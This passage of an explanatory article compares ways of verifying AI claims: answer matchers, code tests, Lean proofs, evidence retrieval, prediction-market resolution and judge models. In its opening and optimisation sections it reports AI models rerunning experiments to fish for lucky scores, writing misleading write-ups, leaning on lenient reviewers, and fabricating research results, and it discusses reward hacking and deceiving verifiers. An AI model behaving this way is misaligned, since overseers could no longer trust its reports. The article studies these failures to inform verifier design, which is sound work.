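# Verifying AI-generated claims: how outside checks, judge models and agreement between models compare

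## What does it mean to verify an AI's claim, and what can do it?

Verifying an AI system's claim means deciding whether to accept it on evidence other than the system's own word. Most of these claims are ordinary, such as that an answer is right, a bug is gone, an experiment worked or a payment arrived. Language models make far more claims than people have time to read, so software does much of the checking, and often that software is another language model. Developers also train models on the results of these checks, which rewards whatever passes. A verifier therefore has to be accurate and stay accurate as training shifts the answers towards whatever it accepts, and evidence that it is accurate now is only weak evidence that it will stay accurate.

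*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI in which a model's account differed from the measured result. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. It compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At similar running times, the part of Sol's technique that fell within the task's scope achieved 15% of the gain.

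The write-ups gave a better impression than that. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which means the luckiest score can be reported as the method's result. Training is partly random, so the scores of a method that doesn't help will scatter around the baseline. If they follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will be about one and a half standard deviations above the baseline on average. In its transcript, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some metrics, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was cheating, confusion or incoherence. Few individual sentences were false, but a reader with only the write-ups would have come away with the wrong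 result, and people had to go through the submissions to find the right one.

### Three sources of a verdict

Epoch's own measurement of the gain is an outside check, a procedure that settles a claim and that neither the claimant nor its checker controls. Answer keys, software tests, proof checkers and real-world outcomes are also outside checks. The formal name for this kind of check is external resolution.

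A judge model is a language model that assesses whether a claim or an answer is correct or good. Often it is given the question and the proposed answer but no correct answer to compare against, which makes it a reference-free judge. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a workflow in which language-model agents develop financial trading strategies and a judge model recommends accepting the work or sending it back for repair.

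The remaining source is cross-model agreement, the share of separately trained models that give the same answer. If models from five companies answer an exam question and four choose the same option, agreement is 80%. Sampling one model five times measures self-consistency, which is weaker evidence because a model can repeat its own mistake. Separate models can also share mistakes, and their agreement is weaker evidence when they have high error correlation, meaning they tend to go wrong on the same questions.

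Some research on overseeing AI systems calls a check "external" even when a language model performs it. In Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, one model writes answers, a second flags the ones that look wrong, and an external procedure rules on them. That procedure may be a human, a trusted judge model or a debate in which models argue before a judge. It counts as external because the two models under training do not control it. Its verdicts can be noisy, since the theory requires only that they carry some information. The trading-strategy system has a panel of this kind alongside its internal judge. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro independently assess the same anonymised evidence against criteria that the researchers froze beforehand, and DeepSeek V4 Pro arbitrates when the two disagree on a point that matters for acceptance. The verdicts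 never go back to the agents developing the strategies. This makes the panel an outside check, but it does not reduce the errors that its judge models make.

A checker that somebody else built can also end up under the claimant's control. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* covers a study in which agents spent up to six days on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The researchers told the agents to review their drafts with a subagent and several outside AI reviewing tools, but the agents decided which verdicts to rely on. They gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. On one paper, the agent's own review never recommended acceptance over ten rounds of revision. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference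 reviewers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Such expert graders are slow and expensive. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that this is partly why most tests of AI research ability keep to narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. Judge models and agreement between models matter most for tasks where success is harder to verify.

### Error rates and base rates

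To score a verifier, researchers compare its verdicts with ground truth, the correct answer according to the best available standard. The true-positive rate is the share of correct claims that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong claims that it accepts. Discrimination, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A verifier that accepts 95% of correct claims and 95% of wrong ones has a discrimination of zero, so its acceptance gives no information about whether a claim is correct.

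A verifier's discrimination score doesn't show which kind of error it makes more often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites a judge model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones, for a discrimination of about 50 percentage points. It also cites a scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, for a discrimination of about 59 points. These figures can't be used to rank the two models because the test sets differed (the wrong answers in the second were artificial corruptions), but users would notice that the judge is lenient and the scoring model strict.

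Users want to know how likely an accepted claim is to be true. This depends on the verifier's error rates and on the base rate, the share of all the claims being checked that are true. With base rate *p*, true-positive rate *T* and false-positive rate *F*, the share of accepted claims that are true is *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Suppose a judge checks 100 claims, 80 of which are true, and accepts 90% of the true ones (72) and 30% of the false ones (6). Of the 78 accepted claims, 72 are true, or about 92%. If something then polishes the false claims until 90% of them also pass, the judge accepts 72 true claims and 18 false ones, so only 80% of the accepted claims are true. That is the same percentage as before the check, so the check has added nothing. Meanwhile, the acceptance rate has risen from 78% to 90%, which will look like an improvement to anyone who tracks only that rate.

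A low base rate of true claims makes a judge's acceptances less reliable even when no claims have been polished. If only 20 of the 100 claims are true, the original judge accepts 18 true claims and 24 false ones, so an accepted claim is more likely false than true. The same problem affects verifiers that flag bad items. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of tools that look for fabricated citations, reports that the best independent verifier's flags are right only about 16% of the time when 2% of citations are fabricated, a rate the paper describes as realistic for a publication venue. That figure implies that the verifier is roughly nine times as likely to flag a fabricated citation as a genuine one, but most of its flags are still wrong because genuine citations outnumber fabricated ones by 49 to 1.

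Base rates also complicate comparisons between verifiers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained two copies of a coding model, one with rewards from a smaller judge model and the other with rewards from a larger one. The code that the smaller judge accepted was correct less often, but the paper cautions that this may be partly because the two trained models differed in how much correct code they wrote.

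### Four conditions a verifier may face

In the worked example, the false-positive rate rose from 30% to 90%. Whether such a rise happens depends on how the claims reach the verifier.

When an AI makes ordinary errors, its mistakes are unrelated to the verifier, and error rates measured on a benchmark also hold in actual use as long as the claims are similar.

In selection, a system generates many answers and submits one that the verifier accepts or scores highest. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) works out what this can achieve. Let *s* be the chance that the verifier accepts a given attempt and *a* the chance that the attempt is both right and accepted. After *N* attempts, the system delivers a right answer with probability (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*), which approaches *a*/*s* as *N* grows. Suppose a model gets a hard question right 20% of the time, and the judge still accepts 90% of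 right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The system then succeeds 18% of the time with one attempt, 40% with five and 43% with ten, after which more attempts add almost nothing. The chance that at least one of the ten answers is right is 89%. The gap in the title of *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) is this difference between how often the samples include a right answer and how often the verifier picks one.

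Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote isn't a reliable fix, because a wrong answer that the judge accepts on most calls will pass the vote even more often. Picking the top score adds the problem of Epoch's reruns, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck.

Training against the verifier also changes the answers themselves. The model in training, called the policy, writes answers, the verifier scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this process mathematically and found that its direction depends only on the sign of the verifier's discrimination. Wrong answers disappear if discrimination is positive and replace the right ones if it is negative, while at zero training pushes the policy in neither direction. Verifier errors that leave discrimination positive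 slow learning but don't change where it ends. When the researchers trained a small model to write Python and corrupted its rewards at chosen rates, accuracy rose when discrimination was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

Taken alone, this is encouraging for the use of weak verifiers, since even the lenient mathematics judge is 50 points above zero. But the experiments used fixed error rates set by the researchers, whereas a judge model's errors have patterns that a policy can learn. Rad and colleagues note that both rates may drift during training, so their equation gives the direction of learning only at a given moment. In the worked example, the judge falls from 60 points to zero.

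Selection and training both apply optimisation pressure, which can produce reward hacking, meaning a higher score from the verifier without the quality the score was meant to measure. Epoch's reruns are a probable case. Another comes from OpenAI, which, R&D World reports, acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its documentation for GPT-5.6.

None of this requires a model to want anything. Agarwal and colleagues say an agent has an "incentive" only in the sense that the training signal makes a behaviour more probable. Deliberate deception also requires the claimant to choose its answer in order to get a false claim past a particular verifier, and the claimant may adapt as the questions come. Behaviour alone may not distinguish this from reward hacking. Epoch's transcripts show both models recognising that reruns would inflate their scores,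 but Owen and Bye stop short of calling the behaviour intentional. The distinction matters when designing a verifier because past error rates are no guide to a claimant that can change its approach.

### Soundness

Soundness would help against such a claimant. It limits how often a false claim passes, whatever strategy the claimant uses. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) pairs it with completeness, which limits how often the verifier rejects an honest proof of a true claim. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives the strictest form of soundness, in which the verifier gives a score of zero to any possible solution with a wrong answer, on every problem.

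Average accuracy cannot establish this, because an average depends on which wrong claims went into it. Suppose a judge accepts 1% of the wrong answers in a large test, always because of the same rare kind of mistake. If training has pushed a model towards that mistake, the judge's false-positive rate on the model's wrong answers is 100%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a milder case, in which models were trained on software tests that were too permissive but still separated good code from bad on average. Performance on new problems stayed within the margin set in advance, but close to half of the reward that leaked through gaps in the tests went to code with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that could have been identified beforehand.

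When a check offers a guarantee, the guarantee comes from how the check is structured. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference schedule that a model claims is free of conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement for the schedule, draws one at random and checks it against fixed records. If one of 100 requirements fails, each draw has a 1% chance of finding it, whatever the model says to defend the schedule. Reducing the risk of wrongly accepting the schedule to below 5% takes about 300 draws, while checking the whole list once would take only 100 checks.

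Random checks work well when a false claim has to fail many of them. Freivalds' test of a matrix product, another of the paper's examples, multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector of zeros and ones. A wrong product fails each round at least half the time, so its chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million. For large matrices, this takes much less work than redoing the multiplication. A checker who carries out only nine checks in ten correctly still catches a wrong product at least 45% of the time per round, and needs a few more rounds to reach the same confidence.

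There is no such argument for a judge model. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had one model question another about its answers and found that on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the accuracy of the verdicts fell to near chance because the judge lacked the knowledge to tell a good defence from a bad one. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a judge rejected most of the wrong answers that another model was told to defend, but the simulations tested only one way of arguing, and a different way could fool the judge more often. Agarwal and colleagues apply the random draw to ordinary judges by having an external judge review every flagged answer and a hidden random share of the rest. This limits how many errors can escape review, but not how many the judge will then get wrong.

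## How reliable are checks against the outside world when nobody games them?

The conference schedule and the matrix product are easy to check because someone has already defined exactly what counts as an error. Most claims are less precise, such as "the answer is right" or "the bug is fixed", and someone has to turn them into something a procedure can test. Many errors in outside checks come from that step. Five kinds of check are common: matching an answer key, running tests on code, checking a formal proof by machine, comparing a claim with retrieved evidence, and waiting to see whether a predicted event happens.

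### Answer keys

The simplest check compares a model's final answer with an answer key. A program extracts the answer from the response, standardises its format and compares it with the key, using text rules, a numerical tolerance or algebra software. This takes very little computation per answer, but it only works for questions with a short, known answer. It also doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess passes. The designer has to decide which differences matter, such as whether to accept 0.5 when the key has 1/2.

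These programs rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular matchers on models' answers to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accepted less than 60% of the right answers. The share also fell as the models giving the answers got stronger, because only strong models solve the complicated problems on which matchers do worst. To decide which answers were right, the researchers used GPT-4o as a judge model with access to the answer key, and they found that it agreed closely with people on a sample of 1,000.

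Many of the wrong rejections have trivial causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning and ran the results through four matchers. The best accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the worst 53.8%. These aren't error rates for normal use, since real answers don't contain these rewrites in the same proportions. For one matcher, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to get it rejected. *TinyV* (2025) describes a matcher that can reject "f(x)=2x" because the answer key has a space between the 2 and the x. Two configurations of the same software library gave different verdicts on half of Xin's pairs of original and rewritten answers, so a model's benchmark score depends partly on settings that papers almost never report.

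Xin also found a matcher that accepts wrong answers in a completely predictable way. It allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, which is sensible for rounded decimals but also lets 10,001 pass when the key is 10,000. On answers that were off by one, its false-positive rate averaged 16%, but the rate was 100% when the key was 10,000 or more and 0% when the key was smaller.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a rule-based matcher checked 500 answers from a small mathematics model. It rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. For example, it rejected 0.028672 because the answer key gave the same value as a fraction, 448/15625.

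The lenient mathematics judge from *Checking the Checkers* marked the same 500 answers, accepting 168 wrong ones and rejecting 81 right ones. The review gives these errors as percentages of all 500 answers, not of the wrong and right answers separately, which makes the judge look much better than it was. Its discrimination was below 4 points, not close to 50, whatever the mix of right and wrong answers.

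A matcher's rejection is therefore weak evidence that an answer is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. The answer key can also be wrong, which better matching software can't fix. The same review reports errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of graded mathematical reasoning.

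### Tests on code

Tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares its behavior with what is expected, which shows only how the program behaves on those inputs. Running the tests takes no human time, but writing good ones does.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A coding agent gets a description of the problem and writes a patch, or set of code changes, to fix it. As *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains, the benchmark then runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they made their own fix. If those tests pass, the patch counts as correct. The developers wrote the tests to confirm their own fix and had no reason to check for every way a different fix could be wrong.

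Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, measured how many wrong patches get through this way. They had language models write extra tests for the code that each fix touches, then generate plausible but wrong patches and write more tests to catch those. The top 30 agents on the leaderboard had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In one task from Django, a web framework, the code has to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed without converting other kinds of password, such as numbers. The stronger test caught them.

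The 19.78% is the share of accepted patches that were wrong. The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong patches that were accepted, can be estimated roughly from the same numbers. Thirty agents each attempted 500 tasks, and the original tests accepted 11,041 of the 15,000 attempts and rejected 3,959. If all the rejected attempts were wrong and the stronger tests are right about the accepted ones, the original tests accepted 2,184 of 6,143 wrong attempts, or about 36%.

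That figure is probably too high, because tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring the developers' own fix to pass and loosening tests that rejected equivalent fixes, but they relied on a vote among three language models to decide which fixes were equivalent. *Checking the Checkers* discusses a set of simpler Python tasks where only about half of the programs that stronger tests newly rejected were wrong. If the same were true of the SWE-bench patches, the false-positive rate would be about 22%, which is still high for a check that many people treat as objective.

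Researchers find more gaps in the tests when they look harder. An earlier project, UTBoost, also used language models to add tests, but it strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 tasks. Yu and colleagues did so for 251. They then strengthened the tests for a similar share of a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best agent solved 45.89% of tasks, so tasks that are difficult for agents can still have weak tests.

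### Formal proofs

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and rules of logic. This outside check comes closest to soundness, because no invalid proof passes unless the kernel has a bug. But the kernel checks only whether the formal statement follows from the axioms, so people still have to confirm that the statement matches what they meant to prove.

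Mathematicians had an unusually good chance to do this for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It says that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes as too much for any human to digest.

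The statement, by contrast, fits on one line: if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. That line was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the work 16 months before the proof appeared. So the people who wrote the statement had nothing to do with the proof, and experts had time to examine the statement.

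A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and proof were correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. The checkers worked from an exported copy, so code hidden in the original files couldn't run.

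Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes on 64. Some older checkers gave no verdict because they didn't support a construction in the proof, and the log lists them as declining the proof rather than rejecting it. Xin draws the same distinction for answer matchers, since a program that crashes on a wrong answer hasn't detected the error.

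The speed is remarkable by the standards of mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, but only after publication, at least two more years and general acceptance by mathematicians. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the institute's website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Machine checking can take a lot of computing power, though. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recounts an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

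Formal statements are easier to get wrong than they look. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that reads the same but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove can go unnoticed for much longer. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how an AI system called Aristotle solved problem 124 in a database of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

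Contradictory assumptions are even worse, because they can be used to prove anything. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. Its translation back into ordinary mathematics had passed as faithful, but two of its assumptions turned out to be incompatible. The project now replaces each theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and checks whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions probably conflict.

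Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited 13 released versions of five widely used sets of Lean problems. Their software raised 4,833 warnings and proved that something was wrong in 398 cases. The versions overlap and many warnings are harmless, so these counts aren't error rates. The flaws can lower or raise scores. When the researchers repaired 20 problems that were impossible to prove as written, one AI prover went from solving none to solving three. Repairing statements that had been too weak lowered the scores.

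How much people have to read varies enormously. For the Riemann hypothesis it was one line and a well-vetted library. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Sometimes the formal code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, as in about 38 of the 290 mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

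Proof checkers leave more unverified when the claim is about something outside mathematics. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) used Lean to check proofs about a formal model of a game. The procedure rejected all 12 invalid proofs that the researchers planted, but it caught none of the errors they put into the model's rules, because Lean checks whether a proof follows from the rules, not whether the rules match the game.

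Kernels do have bugs, although ordinary mathematics seldom runs into them. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few serious ones for many years, until AI models became good at looking for them and there was a short spike in 2026. Lean now includes con-leche, a checker with a machine-checked proof of its own consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover the compiler that turns the checker into a working program. However, a compiler bug is unlikely to affect both con-leche and con-ron, a second version written in another language. The remaining risk is very small compared with the risk of a misstated theorem.

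### Retrieved evidence

Most factual claims have no answer key or formal statement. To check that a minister resigned on Tuesday, someone has to find documents and decide whether they support the claim. This determines whether the claim fits those documents, but not whether the search found the right ones, whether they are accurate, or what to conclude if the search finds none.

When the facts come from a single official feed, such as share prices or match results, ordinary software can do all of this quickly and cheaply. For anything else, a person or a language model has to read the sources. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, cites two automated systems, each built around a single language model, that answer questions for prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The system from Chainlink Labs was right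 on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84–85% of questions about politics and cryptocurrency. The other, OOTruthBot, is right about 90% of the time and costs about half a cent per question. At those rates, checking 10,000 claims would cost about $50, and about 1,000 of the verdicts would be wrong.

Sports questions are easier partly because a match has one official result and the question can refer to it exactly. Both systems had the most trouble with time. An article from the morning of a vote may describe the expected result, and a model has to work out that the vote hadn't happened yet. A report may also be true but describe an event that happened a day after the question's deadline. Although the documents are outside evidence, a judge model reads them and decides the verdict.

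The human decisions that serve as ground truth can also be wrong or debatable. KalshiBench, the question set that Kota used to compare how well language models settle questions, treats the prediction market Kalshi's decisions as the correct answers. If Kalshi's staff read a question one way and a model reasonably reads it another, the model is marked wrong. An accuracy of 85% on politics therefore doesn't show how many of the errors came from misread evidence and how many from disagreements about what the question meant.

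### Waiting for the event

A checker can test a forecast by waiting for the outcome. If the claimant can't influence the event, no check is further outside the claimant's control. But a forecast for 2030 can't be scored before then, and a single outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability was right. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good. Only a record of many forecasts can show whether events the model rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

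Somebody still has to declare what happened. Prediction markets have developed careful procedures for this because money depends on the answer. The usual contract pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing if it doesn't.

Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, names its sources in advance, as Kota explains. They include official statistics, league results and regulators' announcements. Its staff look up the result, and an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases. This is quick and makes clear who is responsible, but traders have to trust one company, and the work grows with the number of markets.

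Polymarket, another large prediction market, uses a system called UMA that treats a proposed answer as correct unless someone objects. Anyone proposing an answer puts up money as a bond. If nobody challenges the answer within a set period, between two hours and two days, it becomes final. If someone does, people who hold UMA's digital tokens vote on it, which takes another two to four days. They vote in secret and reveal their votes afterwards, and those who voted against the final result lose some of their tokens.

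Only about 1.5% of proposals are disputed, which sometimes suggests that most questions are straightforward. But this isn't an error rate, because it misses wrong answers that nobody challenges in time and may include right answers that somebody does challenge.

People can agree on what happened and still dispute how a market should settle. Suppose traders bet on whether a company will release a new phone by 30 June. On 28 June the company ships it to 500 people on a waiting list, and everyone else can buy it in August. More evidence wouldn't settle whether the phone was released by the deadline, because the criteria don't specify how many customers must be able to get it. A committee or a vote can decide, and that decision is the right answer for the purposes of the contract. But a model that predicted a limited launch in June and a general one in August was right about what happened, however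 the market settles, and a score based on the settlement might still count it as wrong.

Clearer criteria would prevent some of these disputes. The question could require a minimum number of customers, or a page on the company's website that offers the phone for sale. But people probably wanted to know whether they could buy the phone, and each added criterion makes the check easier to apply while moving it a little further from that question.

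### Claims that no outside check can settle in time

For some claims, a check exists but comes too late to be useful. A company deciding whether to act on a five-year forecast can't wait for the outcome. A doctor may learn whether a diagnosis was right only after choosing a treatment. A software patch can pass every available test and fail months later on an input nobody tried.

Some claims can't be checked against an observable outcome. If an agent reports that a project would have failed without its changes, nobody can observe the same project without them, although repeated experiments can sometimes test whether similar changes help in general. Whether a summary is fair or an essay is well argued depends on standards that people apply differently. *Checking the Checkers* notes that developers are extending training with automatic rewards into medicine, science and open-ended writing, where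 they rely on judge models and written scoring criteria.

Even a complete formal proof leaves some claims unchecked. The kernel established within a day that Alpöge's proof works, but it can't determine which ideas in the proof's 17 million lines are new, or whether an AI-written explanation of them is any good.

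## How accurate are judge models when nobody is trying to fool them?

A judge model can give a verdict on almost any claim, including whether an explanation is good, even when no outside check exists or the check would come too late. The best judges now match human experts on some tasks but make many mistakes on others, often because they lack the information they need.

### How a judge model works

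To run a judge, a developer needs a prompt and a rule that turns the model's output into a verdict. A typical prompt, printed in *TrustJudge* (2025), shows the model a question and two assistants' answers and asks it to consider their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model writes a short explanation and then prints A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. The prompt also tells the model to ignore the order and length of the answers, but models don't always do so.

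In pairwise judging, the model compares two answers and picks the better one. In single-answer judging, it sees one answer and marks it correct or incorrect, or gives it a score, such as 1 to 5. Verifying a claim normally takes single-answer judging, because both answers in a pair may be wrong. With either method, the developer can give the judge a reference answer to compare against.

Some judges give a probability instead of a plain verdict. A language model chooses each word by assigning probabilities to possible words, so if the next word has to be "yes" or "no", software can read off both probabilities. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) measures a judge's preference between two answers this way. If the model's provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, a developer can run the judge several times and count how often it answers "yes".

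The developer then sets a threshold, the lowest probability at which the system accepts an answer. Suppose a judge rates 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. It gives 92 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones a probability of at least 0.5, and fewer of each reach the higher thresholds:

| Threshold | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Accepted answers that are right, if 20% of all answers are |
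|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 30% | 62 points | 43% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 15% | 65 points | 57% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 5% | 55 points | 75% |

Raising the threshold lowers both the false-positive rate and the true-positive rate. The strictest setting has the lowest discrimination here, but the answers it accepts are the most likely to be right. It would suit a system that releases payments, while 0.5 might suit one that picks out ideas for a person to read. Changing the threshold doesn't make the judge itself better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge's probabilities may also be badly calibrated (answers rated 0.9 might be right only 70% of the time), so choosing a sensible threshold requires labelled examples.

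A judge that prints only "correct" or "incorrect" also has a threshold, but it is hidden and set by the prompt and the model's training. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts on answers to legal questions with those of human raters. The two agreed on 88.3% of answers, but that figure doesn't show how strict the judge was. The judge accepted about 3% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the right ones, including some that were consistent with the facts but lacked detail.

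### Accuracy against ground truth

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested judges on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a certain group of cells. Software had computed the right answers from 45,441 device records, so the ground truth didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Six question-answering systems produced 4,530 answers, of which only 20.4% were right. The judges were Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open models, and each assessed the answers under three conditions:

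| Judge | What it saw besides the question and answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 0.1% | 97.7% | 98 points |
| | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 66.8% | 58 points |
| | Nothing | 11.1% | 69.3% | 58 points |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 10.3% | 83.4% | 73 points |
| | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 59.1% | 29 points |
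| | Nothing | 45.7% | 58.9% | 13 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer key | 17.0% | 92.7% | 76 points |
| | Retrieved material | 25.6% | 55.5% | 30 points |
| | Nothing | 58.0% | 77.6% | 20 points |

Even the smallest judge did better with the answer key than Opus did without it. The retrieved material, mostly passages from research papers, hardly helped Opus, because eight passages aren't enough to work out the median of hundreds of devices. Only about 62% of the answers that Opus accepted with no extra material were right, because most of the answers it was judging were wrong.

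Much of this does not show in the averages. With the retrieved material, Opus judged 20.8% of the answers to be right, which was almost exactly the true figure because it happened to reject about as many right answers as it accepted wrong ones. Without any extra material, both small judges ranked the worst of the six systems first. That system answered from memory and was right 4.2% of the time, but Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of its wrong answers.

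Judges do much better on some other tasks. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers in mathematics, coding and other subjects, labelled for correctness. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' accuracy ranged from 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B to 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Judges also do well when someone has split the assessment into specific questions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check agents' work against lists of requirements. The best judge had a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on research tasks and 89.4% on coding tasks, while people scored 94.5% and 90.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good items accepted and the share of bad items rejected, so the judge's scores correspond to a discrimination of 89 and 79 points.

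Rejecting a wrong answer is easier than finding what is wrong with it. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, coding, law and Lojban, an invented language, some with errors that experts had identified. They scored models' verdicts with F1, which combines the share of correct solutions that a judge accepts with the share of accepted solutions that are correct. The best model scored 0.98 on Python programs, 0.94 on medical questions and 0.80 on graduate-level science. The science score is less impressive than it looks, because half of those solutions were correct and accepting them all would have scored 0.67.

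The best model named the actual flaw in 80% of the flawed medical solutions and 69% of the science ones. The hardest test used explanations that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model found the flaw in 40% of these, and human experts found it in 26%. The newest models tested date from spring 2025. Another language model decided whether each description of a flaw matched the expert's, so the results include that model's errors.

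Grading proofs for partial credit is hard for people too. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts gave 48 of these solutions marks out of seven. Their marks were identical 58% of the time and within one point 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the expert marks as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

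### Why agreement with people is a different standard

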